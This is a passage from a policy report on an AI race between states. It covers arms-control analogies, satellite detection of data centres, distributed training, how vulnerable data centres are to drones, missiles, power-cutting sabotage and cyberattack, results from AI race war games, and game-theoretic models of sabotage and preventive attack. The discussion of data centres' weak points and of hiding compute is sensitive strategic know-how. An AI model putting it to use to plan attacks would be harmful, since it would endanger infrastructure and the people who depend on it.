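| Reciprocity | Fuel oil during the freeze, then new reactors before dismantlement | Most sanctions relief after Libya agreed to disarm | The same promise from both sides |
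| Assurance | A formal American promise, plus North Korea's ability to restart | Informal promises | Each side's ability to retaliate |
| Outcome | Collapsed after eight years | Libya disarmed, and NATO helped to overthrow Gaddafi in 2011 | Still in force |

The India–Pakistan agreement has lasted the longest, but it also requires the least. It needs no inspectors because a government would know if its reactors were bombed. Inspection matters much more when a state promises to stop work that it could continue in secret, but inspectors can still miss work at other sites, as they did in North Korea.

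North Korea and Libya also differed in what they could do if the other side broke its word. North Korea still had its reactor and fuel, and used them, whereas Libya had handed over its equipment and had only promises to rely on. A state under threat will therefore prefer concessions that it can reverse, while its rival will want permanent ones.

A freeze on AI training would be easy to reverse. Inspectors could check that a data centre was using little power, but its owner might restart the chips within days, whereas North Korea would have needed months to extract its plutonium. Removing the chips would be a firmer commitment, closer to what Libya did, but the owner would then depend on its rivals to keep their promises.

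Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development is closer to the India–Pakistan agreement. The two governments could exchange lists of large data centres without revealing much, since satellites can already find them. They would have to decide whether the promise also covered cyberattacks, theft of model weights and strikes on power stations that serve other customers. They would also give up the threat that MAIM relies on to hold back a dangerous project. India and Pakistan kept building nuclear weapons under their agreement, and a similar promise about data centres would not limit the AI inside them.

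## Whether AI infrastructure can be hidden, spread out or protected

Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so an AI developer could hardly keep its main training site secret the way Iran hid the Fordow enrichment plant for a time. But the developer may find it easier to spread out its work and recover from an attack.

### A data centre and an enrichment plant

Epoch AI, which tracks data centres through satellite images and public records, ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the world's largest in late November 2026. Its owner is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The site's computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts, and its chips have about as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50 per cent to a site's power capacity.

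| | Large AI training site | Enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|
| Power | More than 1,000 megawatts at the largest sites | Probably a few megawatts at most for a plant like Fordow |
| Heat | Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, which large outdoor equipment must remove | Little |
| Size | Several very large buildings | Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain |
| Supply chain | A few foreign and domestic firms make the best chips and the tools for them | Iran builds its own centrifuges |
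| Building time | Under two years for some of the largest sites | Iran was still building at Pickaxe Mountain six years after announcing the project |
| What outsiders see | Construction, cooling and power equipment, but not the work inside | Little from above, though inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium |

Heat is the hardest of these differences to overcome, because a government that puts chips inside a mountain still has to remove more than a gigawatt of heat.

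The supply chain is also easier to trace, because few companies make advanced chips or the tools to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, whereas Iran can make centrifuges out of inspectors' sight.

### What observers can find

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, they estimated about 210 megawatts of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers, which almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook another kind of cooling equipment for towers and got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

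Epoch AI thinks about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true figure would therefore usually be between 71 and 140. The estimates are good enough for comparing countries, but a poor basis for deciding whether a site has crossed an exact limit.

Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. At Meta's Eagle Mountain data centre, Epoch AI saw cars parked outside two buildings and coloured streaks over the cooling fans, which meant the fans were turning. Companies' announcements are less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of an Emirati data centre and a Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both.

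Smaller data centres are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect those above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that size the cooling equipment is unusual for the building, while a smaller site may have the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel. The threshold comes from one analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than this open study.

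This assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten say observers cannot rule out a hidden cluster equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, but they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Even a cluster of 100,000 would be minor by American standards, since Colossus 2 is about 15 times larger. The uncertainty matters more for China, where a secret site of that size would add substantially to known capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at roughly 100,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

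Chip sales also help show how much computing power could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could have no more chips than that, and would probably have fewer, since the missing chips are probably in many places.

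By December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the biggest sites and has better records for the United States, where local governments publish many building and air-quality permits.

Inspectors could resolve some of the remaining doubts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using satellite images and public information to choose suspicious sites for inspection. The IAEA already uses images to plan its nuclear inspections, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes. Without an agreement, governments have to rely on their own intelligence. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the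 other country's help.

Detection may also become harder as chips improve. Since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled about every ten months, but Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months. These rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt doubles roughly every two years. A site just below 10 megawatts could therefore do more computing each year.

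Finding a building still does not reveal what its owner is doing there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch AI has more success, partly because it also reads permits and company documents, but it often cannot tell who is renting the chips. Arnold's objection to MAIM, that satellites cannot detect better algorithms, applies even when a site's location is known. A state that wanted to stop a particular training run could therefore know where every data centre is and still not know which to attack.

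### Training on several sites

Developers usually split a training run between sites by giving each site a copy of the model and different data to learn from. At each step, every site calculates how the model's numbers, called parameters, should change. The sites then average these changes so that their copies stay identical. Chips in one building exchange the changes over short, very fast links, but chips in different cities have to share a much slower connection.

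If a model has a trillion parameters and each change takes two bytes, a site has to send about 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per exchange. This takes 16 seconds at 1 terabit a second. If the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, exchanging changes after every step adds 160 per cent to the training time, so a 100-day run would take 260 days. Exchanging changes only once every 100 steps adds 16 seconds to every 1,000 seconds of calculation. That is 1.6 per cent, which adds less than two days to a 100-day run.

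This example is simplified. Engineers can save time by compressing the changes or sending them while the chips work on the next step, but they lose time when a link fails or one site is slower than the others. Distance would cause little delay here, since light travels 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre in about five thousandths of a second. Distance would matter much more if the developer put different parts of the model in different cities, because the sites would then have to exchange partial results many times in every step.

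Exchanging changes less often can also make the model worse. Between exchanges, each copy learns from its own data and drifts from the others, and their average may be worse than a model trained in one place. If the developer needed 10 per cent more computing to reach the same quality, that increase would far exceed the 1.6 per cent spent on communication.

Researchers have had some success with infrequent exchanges. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team reported that its DiLoCo method matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, in tests with eight groups of chips and fairly small models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a ten-billion-parameter model across three continents. That model is a hundredth of the size of the one in the example above, so the result does not show that the method would work as well for a leading model.

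Google reported in 2023 that it had split a much larger training run, for Gemini Ultra, then its biggest model, across several data centres, using a private network fast enough to keep the chips synchronised. This is stronger evidence that dispersed training can produce a leading model, but few developers own such a network, and an attacker could cut it.

China may be trying to build something similar. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that a Chinese test network linking 40 cities is 98 per cent as efficient as a single data centre. Introl is a data-centre services company, and its account is weak evidence of what the network can do. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that anyone has trained a leading model on the network.

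Dispersal would do little to hide a project the size of Colossus 2. If SpaceXAI divided it equally among ten sites, each would still have about 125 megawatts of computing equipment, more than ten times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. But an attacker would have to hit more places. If the sites exchanged data infrequently, each could also keep working through a short break in the connection.

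Commercial growth has already spread some developers' computing across several sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of at least six American sites, which belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and others. Anthropic may not be able to train one model across all of them, but it would still have computing power if it lost one. Unlike China's Third Front, this dispersal has cost little extra, because the developers wanted the capacity anyway.

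### Protection against different attacks

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build. Servers and networks account for $26 billion, and land, buildings and utilities for the other $12 billion. If protection doubled the cost of the land, buildings and utilities, the total would rise by about a third. A government that considered the site essential might accept that increase.

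Drone attacks are probably the easiest air attacks to defend against, and the UAE's redesigned campus may include several defences against them. Concrete can protect the chips, which are the most expensive part, but not the outdoor cooling equipment. A developer can keep spare cooling units and transformers to shorten the outage after a hit. Nobody has published good figures for what a complete drone defence of a large data centre would cost.

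Protection against missiles would have to be much heavier, and the delay could matter more than the expense. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried site would take six to ten years to build if a normal one takes two. Even a six-year project would therefore add four years, during which the power capacity of the largest single site would increase almost thirtyfold at the recent rate of growth. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, but a buried site could still easily be out of date when it opened.

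The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its value. If the cost rises in proportion to size, a gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion per year of delay. Burial would also leave the cooling equipment and power lines exposed. The German engine factory in a gypsum mine had a similar weakness, because it depended on power stations that bombers could reach.

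A data centre's location may protect it better than burying it would. The Modern War Institute expects data centres inside the United States and China to be fairly safe from all but the most aggressive attacks, because few enemies would risk striking either country on its own soil. Sites in smaller countries lack that protection. Brookings warns that building overseas could put some of America's most important strategic assets in a volatile region.

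Saboteurs could avoid the danger of an open attack by targeting the power supply. Most data centres have backup generators, often enough to run the whole site. Epoch AI finds that full backup is becoming less common at the largest AI data centres. Without it, owners may have to shut down some of their chips in a long power cut. A company can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, so it may reasonably spend less on generators for training than for a service that customers use all day.

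Cybersecurity looks weaker than physical protection at many American sites. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a report that found security at leading AI companies "completely inadequate" against attacks by foreign governments, although it had improved. IAPS lists dangers that ordinary security may miss, including equipment tampered with before installation and electrical signals that reveal secret keys. It argues that companies underinvest in security because they do not bear all the harm of a breach. Protection is cheaper to design into a new data centre than to add later, and construction is fast, so governments have little time to set rules.

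### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller propose a Rideout strategy for the United States, which combines a resilient AI industry with defences against AI-enabled weapons. They worry about an all-out race in which each government expects that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

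If American AI can recover quickly, a rival gains less by attacking it. Washington also has less reason to panic when a rival pulls ahead if the American military can cope with an enemy's new weapons. The strategy would not restrict AI research, so the United States could keep improving its models, and it would not have to treat every rival advance as a reason to race or attack.

This is nearly the opposite of MAIM and closer to Mazarr's preference for resilience. Jackson (2026), another RAND researcher, makes an economic case for it in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He argues that countries compete to accumulate the benefits of AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, so the country with the best models may not gain the most.

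The Rideout strategy is most convincing if AI advances gradually enough for defences to keep up. If the first superintelligence could defeat any defence, a country that had survived until then would still lose. MAIM's proponents take that possibility seriously. A government that is unsure who is right still has reason to buy cheap forms of resilience, such as spare transformers, which would also help after a storm or an accident. Leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle as a reserve is harder to justify, because a company could instead use its extra chips to serve customers and move them to training in an emergency.

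### Proposals and policy in the United States

The US government has done less to protect data centres than many analysts want. A 2024 presidential memorandum kept the 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, communications and information technology, without adding one for data centres. Many data centres fall under the existing sectors anyway. The designation mainly brings planning and shared information and does not entitle a site to air defence.

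The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. IAPS proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, develop such a standard in stages, starting with current best practice. Governments could then require companies to meet it before selling services to the government or receiving an export licence. No standard specifically for AI data centres existed when IAPS made the proposal.

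IAPS also recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hire managers to fund work on secure AI hardware, and that the Commerce Department find replacements for important Chinese components. As far as is publicly known, the government has not adopted these recommendations.

Congress has gone further on reporting cyberattacks. In 2022 it passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security to make operators of critical infrastructure report them, but the department had not finished the detailed rule when IAPS wrote. IAPS wants the rule to cover AI data centres explicitly. At the time, most AI companies did not have to report breaches, and OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant one in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

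The US government has imposed stricter conditions on some data centres abroad, such as Microsoft's in the UAE, but these protect American technology from theft and diversion, not from drone attacks.

### What survives an attack

A finished model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. The saved state of an unfinished training run is several times larger but still easy to copy to another city. If a company saves a copy there every hour and then loses the data centre, it loses at most an hour's progress, provided it can find other chips to continue the run. The company must also guard each extra copy against theft.

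Most AI researchers do not work in data centres, so many of the people who know how to build the next model would probably survive a strike on one. Iraq expanded its nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, largely because it still had scientists and money. An AI company would have those too, along with working models that could help it write software for replacement systems. It would be worse off if the attacker also targeted its staff, or if it needed all the surviving chips to serve customers.

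Suppose a developer has six equal sites, can train across all of them, and loses one at the start of a six-month run. With five-sixths of its chips left, it would finish in a little over seven months. A developer that lost its only site might have to wait two years for a new one to be built, unless it could rent one. It would also need new chips, and an attacker with influence over the few companies that make them could extend the delay by blocking the sale.

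## War games and mathematical models of a threatened AI project

Engineers can estimate how long a developer would take to recover from an attack, but not whether its government would fight back, speed up development or negotiate. Researchers have explored those choices with war games, in which people play the governments and companies, and with mathematical models, which they use to work out what a state with certain goals and beliefs would do.

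### Players who fall behind

The best-documented game is Intelligence Rising, which British and American researchers began developing in 2018. Players usually form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. The teams simultaneously decide how to divide their AI research effort and which two policy actions to take, and they can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then determines the outcome using dice and each team's scores for budget, diplomatic influence, military strength and cyber strength. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

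Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with eight to 12 players. In "quite a few games", the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from completing "radically transformative AI", the game's equivalent of AGI. By then the companies had normally sided with their own governments. In a typical attack, China and Tencent might discover Alphabet's project and launch a joint cyber operation to halt it or steal the technology. Some trailing sides used military force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

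Gruetzemacher and colleagues say more about the attackers than about how their targets responded. Governments and companies sometimes pooled their cyber defences when they expected an attack, but a dice roll could still let the attack succeed. After a rival stole their research, some teams escalated and others negotiated. Sometimes nobody reacted, and both sides went on to deploy their AI. Open war destroyed data centres and reduced the supply of researchers, but it also gave teams a strong incentive to rush their AI into use. It is unclear how often players chose to harden their defences, make counter-threats, cooperate or accelerate.

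Cutting off chips slowed AI development in these games but didn't stop it. In about a third of the more recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of computing power, and Chinese forces seized the island's leading chip factories. American companies fell well behind but continued their research. In a much smaller and less formal exercise, *AGI × Animals Wargame*, the team playing China responded to tighter American controls by speeding up domestic chip production and buying components from the European Union. The governments also agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed and China began stockpiling food for a war.

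Agreements were fragile in Intelligence Rising too. In the few games where governments agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI together, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

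### Playing American officials

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises focus on the American government. Players take the parts of senior officials on the US National Security Council, according to Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues in *Infinite Potential*. By the time Rich Girven described the project, RAND staff had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. These took up more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out to about 13 players per session.

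RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In it, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it already has AGI and asks Washington for immediate help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players who expected a large advantage from reaching AGI first wanted a more aggressive American response. This finding fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that leaders' beliefs about AI strongly affect the risk of a preventive attack.

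Players also wanted a reliable way to check the company's claim. A government under threat would need one too, because it can't decide how much risk to accept for a project without knowing what it has achieved.

The exercise is less useful for predicting how a state responds to coercion, because China's announcement, though alarming, isn't a threat to attack American data centres. China's moves also come from the scenario, and all the players are American officials, so the exercise can't show how Chinese leaders would react to American threats.

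### How the rules shape the results

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Their finding that governments usually react too slowly is therefore partly a result of the game's rules. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, although they say events later came surprisingly close to the game's schedule.

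The moderator also has a lot of influence. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The increased risk was the moderator's judgement, not a decision by the people playing China, though the game's designers may well be right about it.

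The players were not a representative sample of leaders either. Most of the 43 games took place online, in the United States, or in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, and the organisers found players mainly by word of mouth. All five conference games were at effective altruism events, whose participants tend to be unusually worried about AI. Players from the United States and Europe were often more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. They usually played China as careful about AI safety, which reflects their view of China more than actual Chinese policy.

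A game's approaching end may also make attacks look more attractive. Most of the attacks on the leader came near the end, when the attacker would not have to live with the years of retaliation or economic damage that a real president or general secretary would face.

The evidence also relies partly on the memory of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and wrote the paper. They agreed on the main patterns in a structured discussion, but had filled in standard written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Even if they had counted every attack, the percentage would still depend on their rules, their dice and the people they invited.

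The defence website War on the Rocks distinguishes games like these from analytic war games, which researchers design as experiments, with controlled conditions and enough repetition to test a hypothesis. Cebul and colleagues tested assurances in a survey. Researchers could test them in a game by threatening every group's AI project and giving only half the groups a believable promise as well, though the players would still not be cabinet members in a real crisis.

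Exploratory games are still useful for finding options and misunderstandings that planners have missed. A government might learn that its companies expect military protection it has no plan to provide, or that a rival would read a defensive measure as preparation for an attack. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 officials met in the White House Situation Room to play out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. The details of those exercises are classified.

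### A model of the choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a benefit A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B from using the technology later.

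In a simplified version with invented numbers, the winner's payoff, A, is 100 and the loser's, B, is 40. If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 70. If only one accelerates, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Acceleration by either country also makes AGI more dangerous, which lowers both countries' payoffs.

| Countries' choices | Result if acceleration costs each country 5 | Result if acceleration costs each country 20 |
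|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 77 for the faster country, 53 for the slower | 62 for the faster country, 38 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

When the cost is 5, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Both then end up with 65, although they could have had 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

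When the cost is 20, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, because it gets 62 instead of the 70 it would get if both held back. Two countries that trust each other to hold back can therefore keep doing so. But a country that expects the other to accelerate still prefers to accelerate too, since it gets 50 instead of 38. Abraham and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that greater perceived danger makes cooperation more stable but doesn't guarantee it.

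A threat can be added to this example as a penalty that falls only on a country that accelerates. If the shared cost is 5, a penalty of more than 7 keeps a country from accelerating first. A country that believes its rival is already accelerating holds back only if the penalty exceeds 12. A penalty between 7 and 12 could therefore prevent a race from starting but fail to stop one already under way.

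In the earlier notation, the penalty is (p − q) × H, so it is smaller if the rival might attack a slow project too. A threat could even backfire if it convinces the target that its rival is racing.

The model leaves out important parts of the real choice by assuming that both countries have the same information and beliefs, that governments can control the pace of their companies, and that only one country develops AGI. In Intelligence Rising, however, several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. If finishing second is nearly as good as finishing first, A and B are close together and countries have much less reason to accelerate.

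### When each side can sabotage the other

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but when the game is played only once, both countries choose sabotage. Mutual sabotage is an equilibrium, meaning neither country could do better by changing only its own choice.

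Suppose each country gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 10 and its victim gets 2. These invented numbers form a prisoner's dilemma. A country facing a cooperative rival prefers 10 to 8, and one facing a saboteur prefers 4 to 2, so sabotage is always the better choice.

Root's result is less reassuring than MAIM's forecast, because the two states in this game sabotage each other instead of holding back. The target's best response to sabotage is more sabotage, because giving up its own attacks would not stop the other side's.

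In many games, repetition makes cooperation easier because a country that cheats in one round can expect punishment in later ones. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance after each round that the game will continue. Permanent cooperation is then worth an expected total of 80. A country that cheats gets 10 immediately but only 4 in each later round, for an expected total of 46.

Root finds instead that repetition worsens the competition in his models. He also introduces "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Such a weapon could explain why the threat of punishment fails to deter cheating, since a country can't count on punishing a rival that has become too strong. In the invented example, if cheating has a 50 per cent chance of giving a country a permanent lead worth 150 from the next round onwards, then cheating is worth about 96, more than the 80 from cooperation.

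The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse still, because waiting becomes dangerous even for a government that would rather cooperate.

Root adds risks that grow over time, such as losing control of AI, its misuse, or its spread to more states, and finds that these shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. In the invented one-round game, suppose any sabotage costs both countries 3 because it disrupts safety work. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 7, less than the 8 from cooperation. But a country that expects to be sabotaged still gets 1 from sabotaging in return and minus 1 from holding back. Cooperation therefore requires both countries to believe in the shared danger and to expect each other to hold back.

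### Promises that a stronger state could break

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to think a good outcome often required an agreement letting countries keep their own systems of government after one of them built AGI. But they couldn't see how to make the country that built it keep the agreement. China, for example, might agree to let Western countries develop their own advanced AI and then change its mind once it was ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think preventing this would require safeguards inside the AI and outside oversight of its development, and that countries would have to cooperate on secret military technology to an unprecedented degree.

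Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states may fight even if both would prefer a peaceful bargain, because a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to demand more later.

Suppose two states have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. If the first state attacks its rival's AI project now, it expects to get 70 each year and lose a total of 20 in the war, which leaves it with 120. If it waits, the rival will complete AGI, and the first state will get only 10 next year. Even if the rival gave up all 100 this year, the first state would get only 110 by waiting, so it attacks.

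Both states would be better off if the rival gave up 65 in each year. The first state would get 130, and the rival would get 70 instead of the 40 it could expect from war, assuming that it would also lose 20 by fighting. But once the rival has AGI, it has no reason to hand over 65 when it could get away with 10, so the promise fails even if the rival means it today.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. If AI progress were gradual enough to leave the first state with 30 next year, the rival could offer it up to 130 in total and avoid the war. If the first state lost 40 by going to war instead of 20, attacking would be worth only 100, and it would accept 110. Nuclear retaliation would make its losses much larger. In the model, preventive war is therefore most likely when a single breakthrough would shift a great deal of power and the attacker expects to lose little by striking.

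Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state can work on a bomb while the other sees its progress only imperfectly. The observer has the most reason to attack when it thinks the bomb is close, because it could face a nuclear-armed state if it waits.

Secrecy about an AI project may keep a rival from recognising that moment, but it also makes mistaken attacks like those Arnold fears more likely. The drawback of openness is that it lets the rival see when time is running out.

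### When does a sprint pay?

A threatened AI project has an obvious reason to accelerate, since finishing sooner leaves less time for an attack, but whether this protects the project depends on how the rival reacts. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that acceleration could also make the world more stable, because the long, uncertain period before AGI gives governments more opportunities to miscalculate.

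Suppose a project needs 18 months, and each month there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival will destroy it. It has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each month, so its chance of surviving all 18 is

0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.70.

Now suppose its government can finish in 12 months by adding people and chips. The rival may notice the sprint and become more willing to attack. The project may also become easier to sabotage if its staff skip security checks. The table shows the effect of different monthly risks. The last column assumes an attack would destroy the whole project, and shows how much more valuable finishing early must be for the sprint to be as good as the slower plan.

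| Monthly risk during the sprint | Chance of surviving 12 months | Extra value needed from finishing early |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.78 | None |
| 3% | 0.69 | Almost none |
| 4% | 0.61 | About 13% |
| 5% | 0.54 | About 29% |

The sprint improves the project's chance of survival only if the monthly risk stays below about 3 per cent. At 5 per cent, the government would sprint only if finishing six months earlier was worth a lot. Finishing early might be worth that much if the first state to develop superintelligence could use it to block later attacks, as Mazarr suggests. A government that expected its rival to finish in month 15 might also sprint despite the greater risk, because it would finish second under the slower plan.

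Sprinting can also make the AI more dangerous. If a rushed project had a further 10 per cent chance of producing a model too unsafe to use, its chance of success at a 3 per cent monthly risk of attack would fall from 0.69 to about 0.62, compared with 0.70 for the slower plan if it avoided the extra safety risk.

A project's chance of survival also depends on when it is in danger. Suppose a rival ignores the project for the first 12 months and then, as completion approaches, has a 6 per cent chance of destroying it in each of the last six. The project's chance of survival is 0.69. Cutting the first stage from 12 months to six speeds up the project but leaves that chance unchanged. Cutting the final stage from six months to four raises it to 0.78, if the monthly risk stays the same. A government that wanted to avoid an attack would therefore do best to shorten the stage that most alarms its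 rival, though that may be the hardest stage to rush.

All these calculations assume that a successful attack ends the project. A developer with copies of its model and spare computing power might lose only part of the project's value. If it could save half, the early finish would need to be worth about 14 per cent more than the slower plan, instead of 29 per cent, to justify a sprint at a 5 per cent monthly risk. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend as an alternative to racing could therefore also make sprinting less risky for a government that still wants to finish first.
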